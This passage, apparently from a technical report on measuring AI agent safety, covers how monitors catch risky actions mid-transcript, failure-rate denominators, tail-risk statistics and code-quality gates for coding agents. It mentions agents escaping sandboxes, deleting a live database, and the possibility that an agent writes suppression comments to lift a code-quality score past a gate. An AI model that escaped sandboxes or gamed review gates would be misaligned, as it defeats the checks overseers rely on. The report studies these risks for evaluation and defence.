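A gate has to work with another unit, the transcript so far. Wang and colleagues cut off each risky transcript just after its first risky action and mixed the shortened transcripts with unfinished safe ones. Sonnet recognised 87.5% of the complete risky transcripts but only 40% of the shortened ones. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, recognised 45% of the shortened ones.

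Some of this fall is arithmetic. A risky transcript contains 2.3 risky steps on average, so a monitor with an independent 40% chance of flagging each one would flag about two thirds of these transcripts. The rest of the fall may arise because later steps reveal the consequences of earlier ones.

These models all date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The synthetic transcripts come from only 30 basic settings, and the 60 cases reconstructed from real audits are too few to rank models reliably. Even so, a developer should not use a monitor's score on complete transcripts to estimate how many harmful actions the monitor would stop in progress.

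### Published rates with different denominators

Published failure rates can count different units even when they are all percentages. Gray Swan's 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon is a share of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, while Anthropic reports a share of scenarios for its sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2. The two measures are the same if each scenario has one run. With repeated runs, failures in 8.0% of runs could mean cheating in 8% of scenarios or in all of them.

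The share of scenarios that an agent fails can also depend on how many times the evaluator runs each one. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of leaving the sandbox in any run. If a single escape counts as failing the scenario, the agent fails about 5% of scenarios with one run each and about 40% with ten.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a narrower denominator for its "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so correct answers don't enter the calculation. Two invented models show the effect on 100 questions:

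| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| Model Y | 40 | 18 | 42 | 30% | 18% |

X has twice the hallucination rate of Y but gives a third fewer wrong answers. The hallucination rate helps show whether a model admits ignorance. A user who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong needs the last column, or the share of the model's given answers that are wrong, which is 13% for X and 31% for Y.

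Such differences are easy to miss when different scores share a name. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and the definitions of their scores. A "safety score" can measure whether a model kept forbidden information secret, whether it suited an individual user's needs, or how well it did on a weighted set of medical questions. "Accuracy" can refer to moderation labels, factual answers or obedience to explicit rules.

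Some benchmarks count every successful attack, while others count each successful strategy once. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed and 96 of those successes use the same trick, the success rate is 10%, but there may be only five strategies that work. The success rate is more useful to an operator who expects many copies of one attack, and the strategy count to a developer deciding how many weaknesses to fix.

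Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a register giving each score's exact definition, judge and method of aggregation. This would be useful and take little work. The catalogue gives examples but no count of how often scores with the same name differ, so the size of the problem is still unclear.

### What one incident record contains

The unit varies even more in counts of real incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives each event or campaign one record, so each adds one to the total however many people or systems it affected. One record covers the deletion of a live database by a coding agent at the company Replit. Another covers a research demonstration in which people downloaded a package more than 30,000 times, and a third covers 11,908 leaked credentials that still worked.

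The curators began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates so that an event described by several sources would count only once. But this makes the total a poor measure of how many people were affected. If they counted victims instead, one large campaign could outweigh hundreds of separate failures from which developers might learn more.

The share of records that involve actual harm also depends on which records are in the denominator:

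| Records included | Number | Involving actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 487 | 38% |
| The agent itself acted | 380 | 33% |
| The system used generative AI | 441 | 32% |
| Generative AI, and the agent acted | 336 | 24% |
| The same, with high-confidence evidence only | 314 | 22% |
| Generative AI, and the agent acted, without the ten largest sources | 166 | 40% |

The last row shows the effect of a few prolific publishers. Leaving out the largest source, an independent research site, raises the 24% to 31%. None of these figures can be converted into a failure rate per run, because nobody knows how many runs took place without an incident. If the number of records doubled in a year while use of agents tripled, the risk per run could have fallen.

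### Settling on a unit

If one agent has fewer bad steps, bad transcripts and bad scenarios than another, a buyer can prefer it without deciding which unit is best. A buyer cannot do this with agents C and D, because D has fewer bad steps but C has fewer bad transcripts.

The test works only if the alternative units are reasonable. Among thousands of arbitrary groupings, some will contradict almost any conclusion, as happened with Iowa's maps. The evaluator should list the units before seeing the results and include only those that matter to somebody, such as a task, a customer or a working day. If a conclusion holds for all of them, the evaluator can report the range and move on.

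When the comparison between agents changes with the unit counted, the right unit depends on the decision being made. A buyer who pays for finished tasks should count tasks, which favours agent C. A company that must notify every customer whose data an agent exposes should count customers, even if one faulty transcript exposed them all. An engineer who reviews commands one at a time has reason to count steps, since each step takes time to review.

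For a gate that can stop an action, the natural unit is the proposed action together with everything that came before it.

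## Do averages lose rare and severe failures?

Two agents can have the same failure rate, counted in the right unit, and still pose very different risks. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A has a 1% chance of failing each time it attempts a task. B always fails on one task and never fails on the other 99. If each agent runs every task 20 times, both will fail about 20 times in 2,000 attempts. A's failures will be spread over about 18 tasks, while B's will all occur on the same task.

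| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that 20 attempts at one randomly chosen task all succeed | 82% | 99% |
| Chance that single attempts at 20 independently drawn tasks all succeed | 82% | 82% |
| Chance that one attempt at each of the 100 tasks succeeds every time | 37% | 0% |
| Failure rate on the worst task | 1% | 100% |

Neither agent is safer in every respect. Someone who picks a task at random and repeats it every night is more likely to avoid any failures with B, but if they pick B's bad task, B will fail every night. B's fault is also much easier to find, because running each task once exposes it, while A has a 37% chance of completing all 100 tasks without a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random. An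 operator who knows about B's bad task can give it to a person instead, but A has no single task that could be reassigned to prevent its failures.

### Repeating a task and drawing a new one

The second row of the table is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For safety, an attempt succeeds if it does no harm. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a test can pick out the good attempt.

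If an agent succeeds at task i with probability ρᵢ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is ρᵢᵏ. Averaging over M tasks gives

average pass^k = (ρ₁ᵏ + ρ₂ᵏ + … + ρₘᵏ) / M

Raising the mean success rate to the power k usually gives a lower result than averaging pass^k over tasks. For k = 2, the average of the squares equals the square of the mean plus τ², the variance of ρ between tasks. Agent B has a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.0099, so its average pass^2 is 0.9801 + 0.0099 = 0.99. For larger k the gap has no such simple form, but it can't be negative, because the curve xᵏ bends upwards. The gap is zero only if every task has the same success rate, as with agent A.

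Average pass^k applies to a customer who repeats one task k times, while the mean to the power k applies to a customer who brings k independently drawn tasks. Neither measures the worst case. Average pass^20 is even higher for agent B, because all its failures are in one task and it never fails the other 99.

In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, eight attempts in a row would all have succeeded about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), but the measured figure was about 25%. The model must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends treating a large gap between the predicted and measured figures as a warning that repeated attempts share something, such as a prompt or the difficulty of the task. Evaluators should find out what the attempts share before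 treating them as independent.

To estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues take every possible set of k runs and calculate the share that contains only successes:

estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 8,568/15,504, or 55%. Raising the observed rate of 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average. The estimate needs at least k runs of every task. It also assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this assumption is valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's record on its first attempt faces a different task on its second.

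### Stable accuracy, flipped answers

Gains on some questions can offset losses on others, just as they can across benchmarks. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang showed this in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) by placing long strings of made-up words before benchmark questions. The strings contained no information, so a robust model should have ignored them. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it.

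For each question, the researchers subtracted the accuracy without the text from the accuracy with it. The mean of these differences is the usual measure of robustness. They added instability, which is the mean absolute difference, and worst-tail degradation, which is the average loss among the 10% of questions whose accuracy fell most. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

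| Model and test | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of the problem because its accuracy didn't change. Gemini became more accurate overall but lost 21.5 points on its worst tenth.

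Part of any such loss is due to chance. If 100 tasks all had a true failure rate of 10% and an evaluator ran each one ten times, the ten worst would show a failure rate of about 28%, because the evaluator selected the tasks that happened to fail most often. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew fake "before" and "after" groups from the runs without extra text, measured how much instability and degradation appeared, and subtracted it. The figures in the table include this correction, which they describe as approximate.

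The questions most affected differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A developer therefore can't build a list of fragile questions with one model and use it to check another. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The main tests used little or no reasoning, so the losses may be smaller for agents that reason before they act. The losses also reflect wrong answers to exam questions, not rates of harm. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a similar pattern when it reworded questions, which suggests that strange text is not the only cause.

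*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) marks each task by whether the agent solves it on every run, then compares two settings with McNemar's test, a paired test that checks whether more tasks changed in one direction than in the other. If 12 tasks become reliable and 12 others stop being reliable, the test shows no difference. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts along with the test result.

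### Measures of the tail

Worst-tail degradation is one of several measures that give bad cases more weight than a plain mean does. Each measure addresses a different risk.

| Measure | Guards against | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted mean | Costly failures hidden among trivial ones | Enough failures to include the costly kind | The weights can decide the result |
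| 99th percentile of risk | High risk in more than 1% of cases | At least 300 cases, each with its own risk estimate | Ignores how bad the worst 1% are |
| Mean of the worst 1% | High average risk in the worst cases | At least 1,000 cases, with repeated runs | Chance makes the worst cases look worse |
| Worst-group rate | Danger to one identifiable group | Several hundred runs in every group | Depends on the grouping and rises with the number of groups |
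| Maximum | Any single disastrous case | Every case that matters | Grows with the amount of testing |

The 99th percentile needs about 300 cases because a smaller sample has less than a 95% chance of including one beyond it. It can also change abruptly. For the agent that fails in 20% of production changes and 0.1% of routine actions, the 99th percentile of risk would jump from 0.1% to 20% if production changes rose from 0.9% to 1.1% of its work. The mean risk of the riskiest 1% of cases would only rise from 18% to 20%, so it is a better basis for a limit. But estimating this mean takes more data, because an evaluator has to know the risk of each case well enough to tell which cases are in the riskiest 1%.

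A worst-group rate is easier to explain to a customer, but random noise inflates it. If 20 groups each had a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator ran 100 tests in each, the highest observed rate would average about 9%. With five groups it would be lower, even for the same agent. An evaluator should therefore retest the worst group and use the new results, or correct for the number of groups.

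The maximum is the most sensitive to the amount of testing. If one prompt in 1,000 makes an agent fail, a set of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of containing such a prompt, and a set of 10,000 is almost certain to. Repeating the same prompts has a similar effect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, and with 10,000 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples but less safe after 1,000.

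Some of that rise could come from errors by the automated judge that labelled the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests that were always answered safely. A limit on the maximum also puts the developer that tests most thoroughly at a disadvantage, unless the limit specifies the number of attempts.

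### Severity in published benchmarks

Weights matter most when some failures are far more harmful than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. On this scale, an agent with one severe violation in 1,000 tasks rates as safer than one with eight minor violations, since 1 is less than 8 × 0.25. If a severe violation is a thousand times worse than a minor one, the order reverses. Testing cannot show which weights are right, so evaluators need to base them on the harm that violations cause.

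Even correct weights don't help if the test never produces an expensive failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100 per failure, and the rare kind accounts for 91% of it. A test with 200 failures has an 82% chance of missing the rare kind, in which case the evaluator will estimate $100. If the test includes one, the estimate will be about $5,100. An evaluator who enters test results into the formula for expected harm will therefore usually get a figure far too low and occasionally one far too high, even though the formula does include rare disasters, as defenders of averages say.

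Most benchmarks don't attempt this calculation. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. For 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of cases that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify the distinctions, for example with earlier research or industry standards. Grades finer than pass or fail can also be lost when evaluators combine them. AIR 2024 scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 but reports only the share that scored 1, so an ambiguous answer (0.5) counts the same as full compliance with a harmful request (0).

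Yu and colleagues also object to calling these shares "probabilities", because the shares depend on which prompts the designers chose. They recommend the term "observed frequency" and suggest combining it with an estimate of how often such prompts occur in real use. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2% of harmful requests. If one receives one such request per 1,000 conversations and the other one per 10,000, the first will give about 20 harmful answers per million conversations and the second about 2.

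They propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. The margin is sensible when tests are easier than real use, but doubtful as a general rule, because many benchmarks, like OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, consist of cases that designers chose for their difficulty.

### What a clean test can rule out

If an agent's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

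p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 runs with no failures, the bound is about 1%.

The bound is weaker if the runs repeat a few tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found correlations of 0.25 to 0.81 between outcomes on the same task. With m runs per task and a correlation of r, n runs are worth about

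effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose an evaluator gets 300 clean runs by running 30 tasks ten times each. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot, and the table includes that value.

| Correlation within a task | Effective runs | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.48 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 0.81 | 36 | 7.9% |
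| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the clean test, because every outcome is the same. The estimate has to come from other tests, and the correlation between rare violations may differ from the correlation between ordinary failures. The cautious choice is to use the last row, which counts tasks and ignores repeats.

Small agent tests can rule out only high rates of severe failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran its customer-service test on 26 tasks, five times each. An agent with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still have a true rate of 2.3% if all runs were independent, or 11% if all five runs of a task always had the same result.

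Running more tasks again helps more than repeating the same ones. An evaluator who ran 30 of the 100 tasks ten times each would have a 70% chance of missing the task that agent B always fails, while one who ran all 100 three times each would be certain to find it.

Ignoring the correlation can also break a formal guarantee. *Certified Selective Automation* examined a method that lets software decide part of an evaluation and is meant to keep the error rate below a set limit with 95% confidence. On one data set with 32 tasks, eight runs of each and a correlation of 0.80, the error rate exceeded a 20% limit in 17.5% of trials, when the guarantee allowed at most 5%. By the formula above, those 256 runs gave only as much information as about 39 independent runs.

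### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can't run enough tests to observe every failure that millions of users will encounter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a small sample. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a certain behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model has never shown the behaviour in a test, and the queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk.

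The method has three steps:

- Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
- Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line that relates −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare the value is.
- Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

In effect, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. Applying that factor again at each step gives forecasts of 4.6% for 10,000 queries, 13% for 100,000 and 26% for a million.

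Jones and colleagues tested Claude models on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Most of their tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but only approximates the probability of useful instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

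They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes the test queries resemble those in real use, including the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason is that some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a vulnerable kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million user prompts will contain about 100. Extrapolating from the other prompts cannot show how a model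 will respond to these.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and penalise the model when the test set gives a poor forecast for the deployment set. They block any change that would make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze with traps. For one small model on toxic prompts, the median factor was 3.3, which makes the error itself a little over half as large. The training also needs a pool of inputs that already contains the rare kinds, which developers often lack.

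Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs, so 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. An answer 2,000 times likelier in the unsafe version counts as 1/2,000. The method requires access to the model's internals. The researchers also found that harmless rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

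*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts trigger extreme use of computing resources in models that outsiders can only query, and reports results for 12 models. It distinguishes this from ordinary attack testing, which shows where a model fails but not how often users would meet the failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead allocates a fixed number of extra runs to the prompts most likely to hide a failure. This helps a developer find faults, but the resulting failure rate can't be used as an average.

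Developers also need a way to judge forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that evaluators can adjust to penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This suits safety, where an underestimate may lead to a release and an overestimate usually leads to more testing.

### When a tail limit blocks a good agent

Defenders of averages reply, with some justification, that tail estimates are noisy and that strict limits will block useful systems. Suppose a developer may release an agent only if the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is at most 1% in each of five critical groups, and it tests each group 300 times. The agent's true failure rate is 0.1% in every group, a tenth of the limit. A single failure pushes a group's bound over the limit, so the agent has a 74% chance of passing in any one group but only 22% in all five.

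More testing solves most of this. With 1,000 runs per group, the agent can fail four times and still have a bound of 0.9%. Its chance of passing in all five groups rises to 98%, but this takes 5,000 runs instead of 1,500. The objection is strongest where runs are expensive or the limit is extremely low.

Blocking an agent can also increase harm, depending on who does the work instead. If people would replace the agent and they fail in 8% of production changes, a 5% limit that blocks an agent with a 6% failure rate leads to more failures. Before deciding, the developer should apply the same tail measure, including the severity of failures, to the alternative.

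Measuring how much of the total harm comes from the worst incidents would help decide between a mean and a tail limit. If the costliest 1% of incidents cause only a few percent of the harm, a severity-weighted mean will be stable enough to use. If they cause most of it, as in the example with the $1 million failure, a mean estimated from tests is unreliable, and it makes more sense to limit the actions that could cause such a failure.

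An evaluator can also check whether bad cases stay bad by picking the worst tenth of tasks from half of the runs and measuring them again in the other half. Agent B would fail its bad task again every time, which justifies a limit on that task. Agent A's failure rate on its apparent worst tasks would return to about 1%, so a limit on its worst task would respond only to chance.

The most direct evidence would come from recording both measures before release and checking which better predicts the harm that follows. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against held-out queries of the same kind, not against incidents in real use, so their results don't show which measure predicts real harm better. A developer with several released agents and good incident records could make the comparison, but severe incidents are so rare that it might have to pool records with other companies.

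## Code-quality scores as gates for coding agents

A company whose coding agents propose hundreds of changes a day can't ask people to read every one closely. It could instead score the quality of the code an agent edits and send the worst cases to a human, on the theory that agents make more mistakes in messy code. This kind of gate determines which edits need a reviewer, unlike permission checks, which limit the commands an agent may run. Vendors already offer such gates. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* describes one for code that agents write or modify, and CodeScene requires its own agents to use its score, CodeHealth.

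A CodeHealth gate involves two aggregation steps, and either can hide a dangerous case. CodeScene's software gives each file one score based on its functions, and the gate then combines the scores of several files into a decision about a pull request.

### From functions to a file

A code smell is a pattern that signals poor design. CodeScene's product documentation, *Code Health*, lists smells in single functions, such as too many branches or deeply nested conditions, and smells in whole files, such as excessive length or a mixture of unrelated jobs. The software combines the number and severity of the smells into a score from 1 (worst) to 10. Files that score 9 or more count as healthy, and those below 4 have severe problems.

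An agent usually edits particular functions, not the whole file. A file with thirty clean functions and one tangled one has the same score whichever function the agent is about to change. Posnett and colleagues warned that findings about packages may not hold for files, and findings about files may likewise not hold for functions.

Developers can also raise the score without improving the code. Another version of CodeScene's *Code Health* explains how a comment can turn off the check for any code smell in the function below it. CodeScene's review lists new comments like this. A company that uses the score as a gate should probably have a person check them, since an agent could write one too.

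The best way to combine function-level measures into file-level ones is still unsettled. *Investigating the Impact of Metric Aggregation Techniques on Defect Prediction* compared nine ways of aggregating measures such as length and complexity from methods to files, then predicted which files would have defects after release. It evaluated the predictions by AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. AUC equals the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defective file as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

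Adding up the methods' values predicted defects best in at least ten of the 12 software releases. For version 1.7 of the build tool Ant, the sum had an AUC of 0.81, the mean 0.68 and the median about 0.56. One likely reason is that every extra method is another place for a defect, and a sum, unlike a mean, reflects the number of methods. The nine ways of combining the values did not include the maximum, so the results don't show how well a file's worst method predicts defects. Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion about sums in *The Use of Summation to Aggregate Software Metrics Hinders the Performance*.

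### Break rates in healthy and unhealthy files

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested whether AI models break healthy code less often than unhealthy code. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene. The researchers took 5,000 Python programs that people had written for programming contests, about half of them healthy. Each program had 60 to 120 lines and at least one code smell, and passed its contest's tests. They asked models to refactor the programs, which means improving the design without changing what the code does. They counted a program as broken if it failed any test afterwards.

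Five mid-sized models refactored all 5,000 programs. To limit costs, the researchers gave only 1,000 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, and to Claude Code, an agent running on Sonnet 4.5.

| Model or agent | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.9% | 8.6 (6.2 to 10.9) |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | 11.2 (8.4 to 13.9) |
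| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.2 (7.4 to 12.9) |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 15.1 (12.4 to 17.9) |
| Granite 4 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 9.3 (6.6 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 2.7 (−1.6 to 7.1) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 (−1.2 to 4.0) |

The mid-sized models clearly did better on healthy files. The differences for Sonnet and Claude Code are not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that quality stops mattering for stronger systems. Claude Code broke unhealthy files 36% more often than healthy ones, which is within the range for the mid-sized models (17% to 45%). The researchers had about 500 files of each kind, but an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as Sonnet's would require about 2,600 of each, and Claude Code's would require about 3,500.

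Claude Code's break rate was low partly because it changed less, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout. Only 25% of its attempts on unhealthy files both raised the score and passed the tests, compared with 69% for Sonnet.

### What an AUC of 0.55 is good for

Borg and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict which refactorings by the mid-sized models would break a program. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the CodeHealth score is above 9. The trees could use CodeHealth, the number of lines and a measure of the model's own uncertainty. CodeHealth was the most useful for every model, but the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57. This means that, given one program that the model broke and one that it didn't, a tree would rate the broken one as riskier only about 55% of the time.

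Suppose a gate sends every file that scores below 9 to a human reviewer. In Qwen's results, that is 2,499 of the 5,000 files, including 696 (59%) of the 1,178 that Qwen broke. A random half of the files would include about 50% of the broken ones. The gate is therefore a little better than chance, but 72% of the files it sends to reviewers are fine, and it lets 482 broken ones through.

For a single file, the score changes the estimated risk only slightly. Qwen broke 24% of all files. The estimate falls to 19% if the file is healthy and rises to 28% if it is unhealthy. The score can therefore change a decision only if the company's risk limit lies between 19% and 28%. At a limit of 10%, both kinds of file need review, and at 40% neither does.

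The low AUC may understate how well CodeHealth works in a real codebase. All the programs were short and few scored below 7, so the trees were never tested on telling excellent files from terrible ones. AUC is also an average over pairs, so it can hide a small group of very risky files. If ten of 1,000 files always broke and the rest broke 20% of the time, a score that picked out exactly those ten but could not rank the others would have an AUC of only 0.52, yet it would be well worth using. A developer should look at the break rate in each band of scores as well as the AUC.

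Borg and colleagues propose using CodeHealth as a "soft gate", with AI working on healthy code first and more human involvement expected as the score falls. They consider a score of 9 a reasonable reference point for mid-sized models but stress that the threshold depends on the task and the model. For Sonnet, they suggest the safer range might begin at about 8.

CodeScene is less cautious in its marketing. Its *Making Legacy Code AI-Ready* puts the minimum code-quality score for AI at 9.5, and its *AI Playbook 2026* (2026) claims that defect risk rises by at least 60% in unhealthy code. None of the seven increases in the table above reaches 60%, though the playbook may rely on other research.

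### Uncertainty averaged over a file

The trees used perplexity as their measure of model uncertainty. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token (a word or part of a word) in a file, where a token's surprise is higher when the model assigned it a lower probability. A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity was nearly the same for healthy and unhealthy files, so it would be a poor substitute for CodeHealth.

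The averaging may be part of the cause. Borg and colleagues warn that it "masks localized confusion" and recommend studying smaller stretches of code. Suppose 990 tokens in a 1,000-token file have a surprise of 0.5 and the other ten have a surprise of 5. At each of those ten, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 148 options. Yet together they raise the file's perplexity only from 1.65 to 1.72, a change that is easy to miss.

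### From files to a pull request

Agents usually change several files at once, so a gate needs a rule for combining the files' scores. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, used a mean weighted by changed lines, so a file with 200 changed lines counts a hundred times as much as one with two. They studied 465 pull requests by coding agents from 246 repositories. For each pull request, four AI reviewers looked for problems and a fifth agent fixed what they found. They repeated this with three models.

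The study measured how many tokens the agents used, not whether they caused harm. With the size of the change held constant, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. But this association disappeared when file length was also held constant. The median file had 2,146 lines in pull requests that scored below 4, compared with 128 in those that scored 9 or more.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues interpret file length as one of the ways poor quality raises costs, because badly designed files tend to grow long and CodeHealth penalises length. They concede that they can't separate these files from ones that are long for harmless reasons, such as containing tables of data. For a gate, prediction matters more than cause, so if counting lines predicts trouble as well as CodeHealth does, a company can use the line count for free. However, length probably explains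 little of the difference in break rates, because all of those programs had similar lengths.

Doubling the number of code smells was associated with 10% to 19% more comments from the AI reviewers, while the score had no clear relation to the number of comments. This is probably because the score has a floor. Among pull requests that scored below 4, the number of smells ranged from 4 to 70, so very different files can have almost the same score. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody checked whether the reviewers' comments were correct.

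The researchers' early trials also show how easily a study of gates can go wrong. In one trial, CodeHealth correlated at −0.68 with the reviewers' token use, but only because the healthy pull requests were the small ones. In another, 12 of the 13 unhealthy pull requests came from one repository.

A third trial ran 45 pull requests through all three models. Treating the 135 results as independent gave a p-value of .044, just under the usual limit of .05. But a pull request that was expensive for one model tended to be expensive for the others, so the 135 results were equivalent to only about 62 independent ones. Allowing for clustering by pull request raised the p-value to .19, and allowing for clustering by repository raised it to .25. In the main study, the researchers analysed each model separately.

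This study also has ties to CodeScene, which employs Borg and gave the researchers access to its tool. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues disclose this, and add that every study they cite as validating CodeHealth has an author from the company. But they registered their main analysis in advance, published their data and reported the result on file length, which barely helps to sell the product. There is little independent evidence. They cite work by Ramirez and Ekler on a different quality metric. With the same model, that metric's correlation with an agent's success was 0.10 in one scaffold and 0.44 in another.

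### One pull request, several gates

Suppose an agent changes ten files, and the pass mark is 9. Nine files score 9.8, and one, which contains 70% of the changed lines, scores 3.0.

| Gate | Score | Result | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the files | 9.8 | Pass | Nothing |
| Mean of the files | 9.12 | Pass | Nothing |
| Mean weighted by changed lines | 5.04 | Fail | All ten files |
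| Minimum | 3.0 | Fail | All ten files |
| Each file separately | 3.0 for one, 9.8 for nine | One file fails | One file, with 70% of the changed lines |

The plain mean passes the pull request even though most of the work was in the worst file. CodeScene warns that averages "might hide low-scoring files that represent a risk". In an example from its documentation, a 5,000-line file scores 2 and two tiny files score 10. The plain mean is 7.33, but weighting by file length lowers it to about 2.2. This weighting can also hide a problem, because a 100-line file that scores 2 next to a 5,000-line file that scores 10 gives a mean of 9.8. The company therefore also reports the lowest file score.

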